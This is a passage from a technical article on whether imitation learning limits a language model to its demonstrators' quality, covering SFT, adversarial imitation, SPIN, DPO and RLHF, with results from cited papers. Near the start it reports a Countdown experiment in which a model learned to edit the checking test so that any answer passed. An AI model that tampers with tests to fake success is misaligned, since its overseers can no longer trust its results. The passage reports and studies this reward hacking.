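In the four-answer example, suppose the check rejects C and accepts the rest. VARL also leaves the policy's rejected answers out of its discriminator's training. The policy then settles where A and B earn the same reward, giving A two times in seven and B five times in seven, for an average quality of 6.6. SFT would aim for the same policy if the developer discarded every C from the demonstrations. The check has removed the demonstrator's mistake, but D still earns no reward, even though it passes the check and is the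 best answer.

For short stories, Damani and colleagues replaced the check with a language model that chose between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the policy's win rate against the human stories, as judged by a second, stronger model, from 2% to 22%. Training on the preferences alone did slightly better but narrowed the style. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. Training with the discriminator alone made little difference to the win rate, and SFT lowered it.

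In a third experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had to solve Countdown puzzles in one file and return a second file containing the test, which it could alter to make any answer pass. When trained on the test result alone, the model learned to do this. The rate of cheating stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. With VARL, cheating fell to 1% and real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

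That 1% is below the demonstrator's rate because the model matched the demonstrations imperfectly. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated. Against a policy that cheats 1% of the time, the optimal discriminator would score cheating at close to 0.9 and honest solutions at about 0.5, so training would push the rate back up towards 10%. The real discriminator evidently didn't score answers this way. One possible reason is that it also trained on stored answers from a brief period of cheating around step 30, which would have kept cheating associated with the policy.

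### When the demonstrations are exactly right

Bou and colleagues removed the check altogether. Their method, RAL, trains a separate judge to estimate how likely an answer is to be a reference. That estimate is the only measure of quality in the reward. The judge can be much larger than the model it trains. They tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, the puzzle with the editable test, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure.

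| Task | SFT | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown with editable test | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The smaller judges had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 4, 32 and 32 billion. RAL matched training with a verifier without having access to one, though it trained for longer and its lead on the first two tasks is within the margin of error.

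It could do so because two numbers have only one correct product, and the reference always gives it. When the model is usually wrong, the most reliable way to tell its answers from the references is to check whether the product is right, so a capable judge learns to score correctness. It also learns to score near misses higher than wild guesses. This may explain RAL's lead on chemical formulas, since a verifier that marks answers only right or wrong gives the model nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail.

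The demonstrator's average accuracy is still the limit. If every reference is correct, a policy that matches the demonstrations has an accuracy of 100%, which is also the highest a verifier can measure. SFT on multiplication has the same limit but reaches 0.5%, because it trains the model to write the product without any working. The method that gets closest to the demonstrator depends on the task. On chemical formulas it was SFT, and Bou and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters less there.

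RAL's success also seems to conflict with Damani and colleagues' result, where a discriminator on its own didn't meaningfully improve accuracy on the same kind of Countdown puzzle, but the scale of training was very different. Damani and colleagues trained for one pass through 15,000 puzzles at 128 per step, or about 117 steps, with a discriminator the same size as the policy. RAL needed 4,000 steps and a 32-billion-parameter judge to overtake the verifier. Bug fixes are even harder, because a discriminator can separate human programs from a model's by style long before it can identify which ones work.

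Larger judges helped in these tasks because the references were perfect. If the references were mediocre, a larger judge would also be better at detecting answers that improve on them, and so would keep the model closer to that mediocre level.

In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Biomedical researchers then tried to identify the generated abstract when shown it beside a real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, compared with 21% to 37% when the abstracts came from three leading commercial models. An error rate of 50% means the readers could not tell the two apart. The commercial models' abstracts may have been easier to spot because they were worse than the funded ones or because they were more polished, and either would lower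 the error rate.

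## How self-play against human text stops at the human distribution

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a language model to prefer demonstrated answers to those of its own previous version, so it doesn't need the separate discriminator that adversarial imitation uses to score the policy's answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) as a way to learn more from a set of demonstrations once SFT on them has stopped helping. They took the idea from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. A Go program can keep improving after it has passed every human player because the rules of the game decide who wins, whereas SPIN always treats the demonstrated answer as the winner.

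### One round of SPIN

A round starts with a set of prompts and demonstrated answers, and a model that has usually been through SFT on them already.

1. The current model, π_t, answers each prompt.
2. The developer pairs each of these answers, y′, with the demonstrated answer to the same prompt, y.
3. A copy of the model trains to prefer y to y′. The result is the new model, π_{t+1}.
4. The new model becomes the opponent and answers the prompts in the next round.

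The loss in step 3, averaged over all pairs, is

L(π) = ℓ( λ · log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − λ · log[ π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ] )

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z rises. Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer is under the new model than under the old one. The loss therefore falls when the demonstrated answer gains probability relative to the model's own answer. The setting λ controls how far the new model moves from the old one, with smaller values allowing larger moves.

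Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons, uses the same formula with a fixed reference model in place of π_t. In DPO, a person or another model reads both answers and chooses the better one. SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as preferred, without comparing it to the model's, so it would train the model to prefer gibberish if the dataset contained gibberish.

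In the four-answer example, each pair has one answer from the demonstrator and one from the starting model. The demonstrator's answer is better in 30% of pairs, worse in 34.5%, and the same as the model's in the rest. So when the answers differ, the label is wrong slightly more often than right.

### Where training comes to rest

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper assumes that the model can represent the demonstration distribution exactly. It has two parts:

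- If π_t equals p_data, keeping the model unchanged minimises the loss, for any λ ≥ 0.
- If π_t differs from p_data, there is some λ for which keeping the model unchanged does not minimise the loss.

The first part holds because, when both answers come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Since ℓ is convex, a change that lowers the loss for one order raises it for the other by at least as much. No change can therefore lower the average loss, however good or bad the answers are.

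For the second part, Chen and colleagues compare staying at π_t with jumping straight to p_data. When λ is small, the jump lowers the loss by about

(λ/2) · [ D(p_data‖π_t) + D(π_t‖p_data) ]

which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The proof works only for values of λ below some threshold, which depends on the two distributions.

With a suitable λ, then, training can converge only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in discussing their method's limitations, writing that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". They suggest using a target that changes during training to overcome this limit.

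### How far each round moves

Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of a round, provided that training reaches the minimum of the loss and the model can represent the solution:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio in brackets is the odds that the optimal discriminator would give. Dividing both sides by p_data and taking logarithms gives

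log( π_{t+1} / p_data ) = (1 − 1/λ) · log( π_t / p_data ) + constant

The constant comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer to a prompt. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and the demonstrator, measured as a log-ratio, by 1 − 1/λ. A gap of zero stays at zero, so the demonstration distribution is a fixed point for every λ, though the model may not reach it.

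In the example, D's probability falls to zero in the first round for any value of λ, because the demonstrator never gives D. The remaining gap is in B, which the demonstrator gives half the time and the starting model gives 45% of the time.

| λ | Gap multiplied by | B after round 1 | B after round 2 | B after round 3 | Average quality after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 4.87 |
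| 2 | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.497 | 4.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 4.96 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.721 | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 6.00 |

At λ = 1 the model matches the demonstrator after one round, and at λ = 2 the gap between them halves each round. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots by less each round, so it still converges to the demonstrator. At λ = 0.5 it swings back and forth forever, and below 0.5 the swings grow.

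At λ = 0.1, the average quality goes from 5.1 to 5.4, then 3.8, then 6.0. The first and third rounds end above the demonstrator's 4.9, but only by luck. The first overshoot favours whichever answer the old model gave too rarely, which here was B. Had it been C, quality would have dropped first. (Some methods overshoot deliberately, starting from a model that the developer knows to be worse than the demonstrator.)

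The proof of Theorem 5.2 requires a small λ, but Theorem 5.4 makes this unnecessary for this loss. The solution in Theorem 5.4 differs from π_t whenever π_t differs from p_data, so a large λ still moves the model, but more slowly. The two theorems therefore don't conflict, even though exact rounds converge only when λ is above 0.5.

Chen and colleagues set λ (called β in their appendix) to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the fourth. At 0.1, if the old model gave an answer half as often as the demonstrator, an exact round would multiply that answer's weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Their training stopped long before such a large change could happen, since each round made only two passes through at most 100,000 pairs, with very small steps.

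The first step of a round is, on average, the SFT step multiplied by λ/2. In the example, it raises B's score, lowers D's and leaves the other two unchanged. The model therefore moves towards the demonstrator at first and overshoots only if training continues for long enough. A short run can look like steady convergence even when λ is far too small.

Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper recast self-play as adversarial imitation, found another reason a round can stop making progress early. They measured the size of the gradient, which determines how much each step changes the model, and found that it fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001 early in SPIN training. A likely cause is that ℓ is almost flat once the model separates the pairs confidently. This fits an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training for more than two passes in the first round brought only modest gains and did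 no harm.

Li and colleagues also proved that each exact round cuts the divergence D(p_data‖π_t) to at most 1 − 1/λ times its previous value. Their proof requires λ ≥ 1, so it doesn't apply to the λ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used.

### Gains that shrink

The main SPIN experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 of those prompts and their answers. The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

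| Stage | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | – |
| SPIN round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| SPIN round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| SPIN round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| SPIN round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

Another pass of SFT on the same data lowered the score to 57.23, so SPIN learned something from the demonstrations that SFT had missed. DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 reached 61.31 from the same starting point. More than three quarters of SPIN's gain came from two benchmarks, school mathematics and truthfulness, while the general knowledge score fell by almost a point.

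Gains would shrink as a model approached a fixed target, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had reached a limit. But they also cut the peak step size to a fifth in round 3 and raised λ fiftyfold in round 4, which would probably have made the last gains small however far the model was from the target.

The paper describes its demonstrations as human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. Those models were almost certainly stronger than the one being trained. Chen and colleagues don't give the Turbo models' scores, but they do mention a persistent quality gap between the dataset's answers and their own model's. Their model therefore started below the quality of its demonstrations, so its five-point rise is compatible with a ceiling at that quality.

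The experiment doesn't show where that ceiling is, because nobody ran the demonstrator on the same benchmarks. Exam questions also differ from most of the training dialogues, so the result for matched policies may not apply to them. MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, is closer to the training data, and the score on it rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

Some of the answers show the model imitating the dataset. When the prompt was about how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model's answer stated that 55% drive and gave percentages for public transport, cycling and walking that may have been made up. The dataset's answer begins with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer began the same way and gave no percentages. But after three rounds, its answer to a similar question about the economy of Horsham included a disclaimer about lacking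 recent data and then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place, so the model had learned the demonstrator's opening but not all of its caution.

Li and colleagues ran three rounds of SPIN on other models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples, and compared the results with ordinary SFT. The table shows the change in the average of four benchmarks.

| Model | Score before training | Change with SFT | Change with SPIN |
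|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The two methods have the same optimum, and here they produced nearly the same gains. The strongest model gained least, as we would expect if there were a ceiling, although a model with a higher score also has fewer mistakes left to correct.

### When more rounds make the model worse

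Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN for five rounds and tested it on ten benchmarks. When they started from the same SFT model as Chen and colleagues, the average score rose from 38.56 to 41.14 by the third round, then fell to 40.92 and 40.62 in the last two rounds. When they started from Mistral-7B, which had not been through SFT on these dialogues, the average peaked in the first round, only 0.09 points above the starting score.

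These declines are small, and scores on individual benchmarks moved in different directions. Between the third and fifth rounds of the first experiment, the score for following instructions rose from 14.5 to 22.9 and the score for general knowledge fell from 57.7 to 53.6.

Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to the loss. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstrated one, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is the same for every policy, so nothing keeps the model where it is. That is true of a single identical pair, but two long answers from the same distribution almost always differ, and the proof of Theorem 5.2 shows that moving away from the demonstrator then raises the average loss. The model in this experiment also doesn't seem to have been that close to the demonstrator. In the second round, it still gave its own answers higher probability than the demonstrations,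 whereas a perfect match would make the two equal on average.

Overshoot is another possible cause. No one has tested it directly, but a detail of the SPIN experiments offers some support. The formal algorithm takes the rejected answers from the latest model only, but Chen and colleagues used answers from the latest two. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) compared the two choices on a 2-billion-parameter model, using a version of SPIN with a weak pull towards the original model. Over three rounds, the leaderboard average stayed flat when the rejected answers came from one model (46.63, 46.57 and 46.69) and rose when they came from two (46.65, 47.19 and 47.60).

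Mixing opponents should reduce overshoot. If λ is 0.1 and the gap is small, each exact round of training against an equal mix of the last two models would multiply the gap by about 2.2 on average, compared with 9 when training against the latest model alone. Wang and colleagues trained against the latest model alone, which may be why they saw a decline while Chen and colleagues saw steady gains.

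The same paper's remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, written by the original model before any self-play. The new model learns to prefer the demonstration to the answer from the previous round's model, and that answer to the original model's. T-SPIN's score rose every round, from 39.75 after the first to 43.47 after the fifth. SFT on four times as many demonstrations reached 42.01.

The order of the three answers still depends only on who wrote them. T-SPIN also uses an entropy term instead of a comparison with the old model's probabilities. As in Ho and Ermon's method, this term moves the optimum away from the demonstrator. For example, in the first round, when the third answer has no effect, the exact solution under the paper's default settings is proportional to p_data/π_t. A model that already matched the demonstrator would therefore move to giving every answer equally often, regardless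 of quality.

### When the model's answer is better

Li and colleagues state the ceiling more generally than Chen and colleagues do, writing that self-play methods of this kind "implicitly induce a capacity ceiling determined by the underlying imitation target". They treat SPIN as a game between a policy and a reward, where the reward for an answer is λ · log(π/π_t), and propose a variant that keeps the reward within fixed limits. Over six rounds, the variant's scores levelled off after the third.

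Li and colleagues don't measure how many demonstrations are worse than the model's own answers, but the translations into English that Xu and colleagues examined suggest the share can be large. If the automatic scorer used on those translations is right, SPIN would mark the worse translation as preferred in almost three-quarters of the pairs.

Suppose the demonstrator in the four-answer example gives C, worth 1, and the model gives D, worth 10. This happens in 1.5% of pairs. At the start of the round, the new model is the same as the old one, so the loss on the pair is log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1, doubling C's probability and halving D's would cut the loss to 0.22. Halving C's probability and doubling D's would raise the loss to 1.61, even though this would improve the model.

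The other pairs don't correct this. The demonstrator never gives D, so D is rejected in every pair where it appears, including those with A or B. C is the demonstrated answer 30% of the time and the model's answer 30% of the time, so at the start of the round the upward and downward pushes on it cancel out. Training therefore keeps C, which is worth 1, and eliminates D, which is worth 10. The variant with limited rewards has the same fault, because its optimal reward for D is the lowest it allows.

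If a reader marked D as the better answer, the same loss would raise D's probability and lower C's.

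## How comparisons can reward an answer better than any demonstration

In comparison-based training, a person or a model judges which of two answers is better, without needing to know who wrote them. Neither answer has to come from the demonstrator, so an answer that no demonstrator gave can win, and training can then make it more common.

### From judgements to scores

A single judgement records which answer the judge preferred but not by how much. To turn many judgements into a score for each answer, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

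P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / ( exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)) ) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. Zeng and colleagues explain where the formula comes from. Suppose the judge perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula is exact.

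In the four-answer example, if the reward equals true quality, a judge prefers A (quality 8) to B (quality 6) 88% of the time, and D (quality 10) to C (quality 1) almost always.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. For each pair, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, training minimises

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

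If judges choose A over B in 88 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(88/12), or about 2. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

Fitting the reward model is a kind of imitation, since it matches the probabilities of the judges' choices just as SFT matches the probabilities of the demonstrator's answers. But the policy then trains to get a high score, not to match anyone's choices. If judges prefer A to B 88% of the time, the policy can learn to give A far more often than 88% of the time.

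The reward model can learn that D is good only if judges see D or answers like it. The starting model gives D one time in twenty, so if it supplies both answers in each pair, about 95 of every 1,000 pairs contain D and a different answer. Judges would pick D in about 92 of them.

### The best policy for a given reward

The policy trains to maximise its average reward minus a KL penalty:

Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · D(π‖π_start)

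Here π_start is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So the optimum is

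π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from this result in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Solving the formula for the reward gives β · log(π/π_start) plus a constant, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the optimum is the same.

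The demonstration distribution, p_data, doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the optimum only through π_start, which has usually been trained with SFT. The table shows the optimum in the example when the reward equals true quality.

| Policy | A (8) | B (6) | C (1) | D (10) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 5.9 |
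| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 7.8 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 9.0 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

With β = 2, the average quality rises from 5.1 to 7.8, above the demonstrator's 4.9. D's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27, although the demonstrator never gives that answer. The improved policy has a higher SFT loss on the demonstrations than the starting model (1.96 compared with 1.08), so another round of SFT would undo most of the gain.

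The starting model still matters, because the formula multiplies its probabilities. Suppose SFT had first matched the demonstrator perfectly, cutting D's probability to zero. Comparison-based training with β = 2 would then reach an average of 6.9. The average could never pass 8, the quality of the best demonstrated answer, however small β became. Real models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very rare answer may never appear during training. If D began at one in a thousand, the optimal model at β = 2 would give D only 0.7% of the time.

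### When the demonstrator always wins

The gain comes from the labels. Suppose that each pair contains one answer from the demonstrator and one from the starting model, and that the developer always marks the demonstrator's as the winner. Take any two answers, a and b. They meet with a as the winner in proportion to p_data(a) · π_start(b), and with b as the winner in proportion to p_data(b) · π_start(a). The Bradley–Terry model fits these frequencies exactly if the reward is

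r(x,y) = log( p_data(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

This gives A and C a reward of 0, B a reward of 0.11 and D a reward of minus infinity. The fitted reward has no connection with quality. Putting it into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )^(1/β)

This is the result of one exact round of SPIN, with β in place of λ, so the demonstrator's quality is again the limit. At β = 2, the first round lowers the average from 5.1 to 4.87. With the same loss and penalty, but with labels that reflected which answer was better, the average rose to 7.8.

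Some developers still label pairs this way. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) is about software that positions large components on a chip. One approach it describes pairs the position in an expert's layout with a random legal alternative, and always labels the expert's position as better. The random position is probably worse in most pairs, but the labels can never show when it is better.

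Including demonstrations in the pairs does no harm in itself. A judge who is free to reject them provides information about quality.

### Judging and writing

Honest labels help only if judges can recognise answers that are better than the ones demonstrators write. Verma says the main limitation of imitation is that it "cannot reach anything you can only judge", meaning answers that people can recognise as good but cannot write themselves. The *Llama 2* paper compares judging answers to judging art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

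Even the same person can be more reliable at judging answers than at writing them. The demonstrator in the example gives C three times in ten, perhaps out of haste or forgetfulness, but might well see that B is better when shown the two together. *Llama 2* suggests that annotators differ less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, so the reward model soon learns to give low scores to the kinds of poor answers that SFT would reproduce.

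Training on comparisons can also produce a policy that makes fewer random mistakes than the judges do. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one good and one bad, and judges pick the good one only 70% of the time. The fitted rewards then differ by log(7/3). The trained policy gives the good answer 70% of the time at β = 1, but 97% of the time at β = 0.25. A policy trained to match a demonstrator who writes the good answer 70% of the time would also give it 70% of the time, however many demonstrations there were.

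Shared mistakes are harder to remove. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Comparisons help if the judges are better informed than the writers, or look up the facts. If the judges are also evenly split, the two claims get equal rewards, and the model keeps asserting the false one as often as before.

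A model can recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (July 2025) for models that serve as both policy and reward model, scoring each answer by β · log(π/π_start), as in DPO. They call such a model a verifier if it scores every correct answer at least some margin δ above every wrong one.

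The proof constructs a verifier by multiplying the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), leaving the wrong answers alone, and then rescaling. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ more than every wrong one, but the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ = β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that starts out correct once in a million attempts can rank every pair correctly and still be correct fewer than three times in a million.

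Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking a proposed route is easy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a valid cycle. On new networks, the model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly. When asked to produce cycles, it found none, even for the networks it had trained on.

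The theorem shows only that such a verifier can exist, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can find one, at least on this task. Both also show that a good verifier may not be enough to improve the policy, because if the starting model never produces a correct cycle, even a perfect verifier has none to reward.

Judging an answer isn't always easier than writing one. To check the product of two four-digit numbers, a person more or less has to multiply them again. A claim that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle is much harder to check than a proposed cycle, because there is no route to inspect. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, note that checking a factual answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They had their model collect quotations from web pages to support its answers, so that judges wouldn't have to do the research themselves.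 When judges can't tell which answer is right, they may prefer the one that looks better, and training will then reward appearance.

### Better play from poor demonstrations

An experiment with video games gives the clearest evidence that a model trained on a learned reward can outperform every demonstration. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

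For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their real scores. They then trained a reward model on pairs of short clips. The model scored each frame, and the Bradley–Terry loss trained it to give a higher total to the clip from the higher-ranked playthrough. They hid the game score and the number of lives left, so the model had to learn from the rest of the image what good play looked like. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames, without access to the real score.

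| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four it scored more than twice as high. The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, which inflates them a little, but not enough to explain the larger gaps.

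The learned reward wasn't always accurate. When Brown and colleagues checked it against playthroughs much better than the demonstrations, it tracked the real score well in five of the eight games. In Pong it rewarded long, close games, and in Hero the agent scored zero. The huge Q*bert score was partly luck. The learned reward predicted the real score poorly there, but the agent found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations.

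Two imitation methods did much worse on the same games. One scored below the average demonstration in all eight, and Ho and Ermon's adversarial method beat that average only in Space Invaders. Because both methods mostly failed to match the demonstrator, their scores are weak evidence about whether the demonstrator's quality limits imitation. The stronger evidence is that T-REX beat the best demonstration.

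The rankings in that experiment were perfect. When Brown and colleagues used online workers' judgements instead, the workers ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by their real scores, it clearly beat the best human demonstration in three of five games but failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge.

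Brown and colleagues also describe a 2018 Atari system that learned from both comparisons and demonstrations. Its training included a term that always rated the demonstrator's action above the alternatives. Even with thousands of human judgements, the system often performed significantly worse than the demonstrator.

### Summaries, web answers and chat

The first strong evidence from language models came from summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used SFT to train a model on summaries the posters had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. Some pairs included the poster's summary, and judges could prefer the other one. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy against it with a KL penalty.

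Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only by SFT, won 43% of its comparisons. Summaries equal in quality to the human ones would win half the time, so the SFT model fell short of the human summaries and the smaller model trained with comparisons surpassed them. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons did even better. Its summaries tended to be longer, which judges may like, but it won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

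The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Despite this disagreement, the model could improve on the human summaries because the reward model pools thousands of judgements.

Reddit users' summaries are not a very demanding standard, though. The judges rated a summary by how well it conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read it. A person adding a quick line to the end of a post may not be trying to do that, so some of the gap reflects different aims rather than ability.

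WebGPT removed most of this difference. Nakano and colleagues gave people a simple web browser and asked them to research questions and write answers with references. The instructions for writing and judging answers emphasised very similar criteria. The researchers used SFT to train GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between model answers. The best system drew 64 answers to each question from the SFT model and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

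Judges preferred that answer to the human demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, counting ties as half. All 64 candidates came from a model trained only to imitate, and the reward model only chose among them. In the four-answer example, a perfect judge who picked the best of ten draws from a perfectly matched policy would raise the average from 4.9 to 7.8. The average could never exceed 8, because the matched policy never gives D.

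Nakano and colleagues argue that human feedback was essential because they wouldn't expect imitation alone to beat the demonstrators more than 50% of the time, though they add that a less noisy imitator might. They don't report how the SFT model did against the demonstrators, but the 64-answer system beat the SFT model's single answers 68% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds across these comparisons, the SFT model alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that choosing answers by reward took the system from below its demonstrators to slightly above them.

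By 2023 the developers of Llama 2 had come to favor comparisons, though many of them had preferred written demonstrations when the project began. A chart in their paper shows the worst answers gradually disappearing as comparison-based training continued. The paper also proposes that this kind of training is fundamentally what lets language models write better than human annotators on some tasks. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because the chart shows reward model scores, which the training was designed to raise, and the paper doesn't test the chat models against the people who wrote its demonstrations.

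### Comparisons with human experts in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent test, reported in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), evaluators compared replies to online customer reviews from a model tuned on human preferences with replies that people had written. The model's reply won 50.0% of these comparisons and lost 38.7%, with 11.3% tied. Counting each tie as half a win, as in WebGPT, gives the model a win rate of about 56%.

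*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard by comparing models with experts in other fields. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped build its tasks, which cover 44 occupations and call for work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them.

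Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results. Its work matched or beat the experts' 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In later results, the best of the newer models reached roughly 74%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes tests on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. Doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while doctors who wrote without help scored lowest. This fits the idea that people can judge and correct answers better than they can write them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 alone outscored the doctors. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, although it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

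A harder version followed in April 2026. About a third of its examples came from doctors' attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version set up for clinical work, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported a test in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and web access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness, and found fewer failures in them, such as missing a warning sign.

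OpenAI designed these medical tests and ran them on its own models. A more important limitation is that neither these tests nor GDPval isolates the effect of comparisons. The models went through several kinds of training, and the experts they beat had not written the demonstrations they learned from. The results show that current models can produce work that experts prefer to other experts' work. WebGPT and the Reddit summarization work are better evidence that comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrations, because both tested models against the same kind of demonstrations the models had trained on.

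### Rewards from automatic checks

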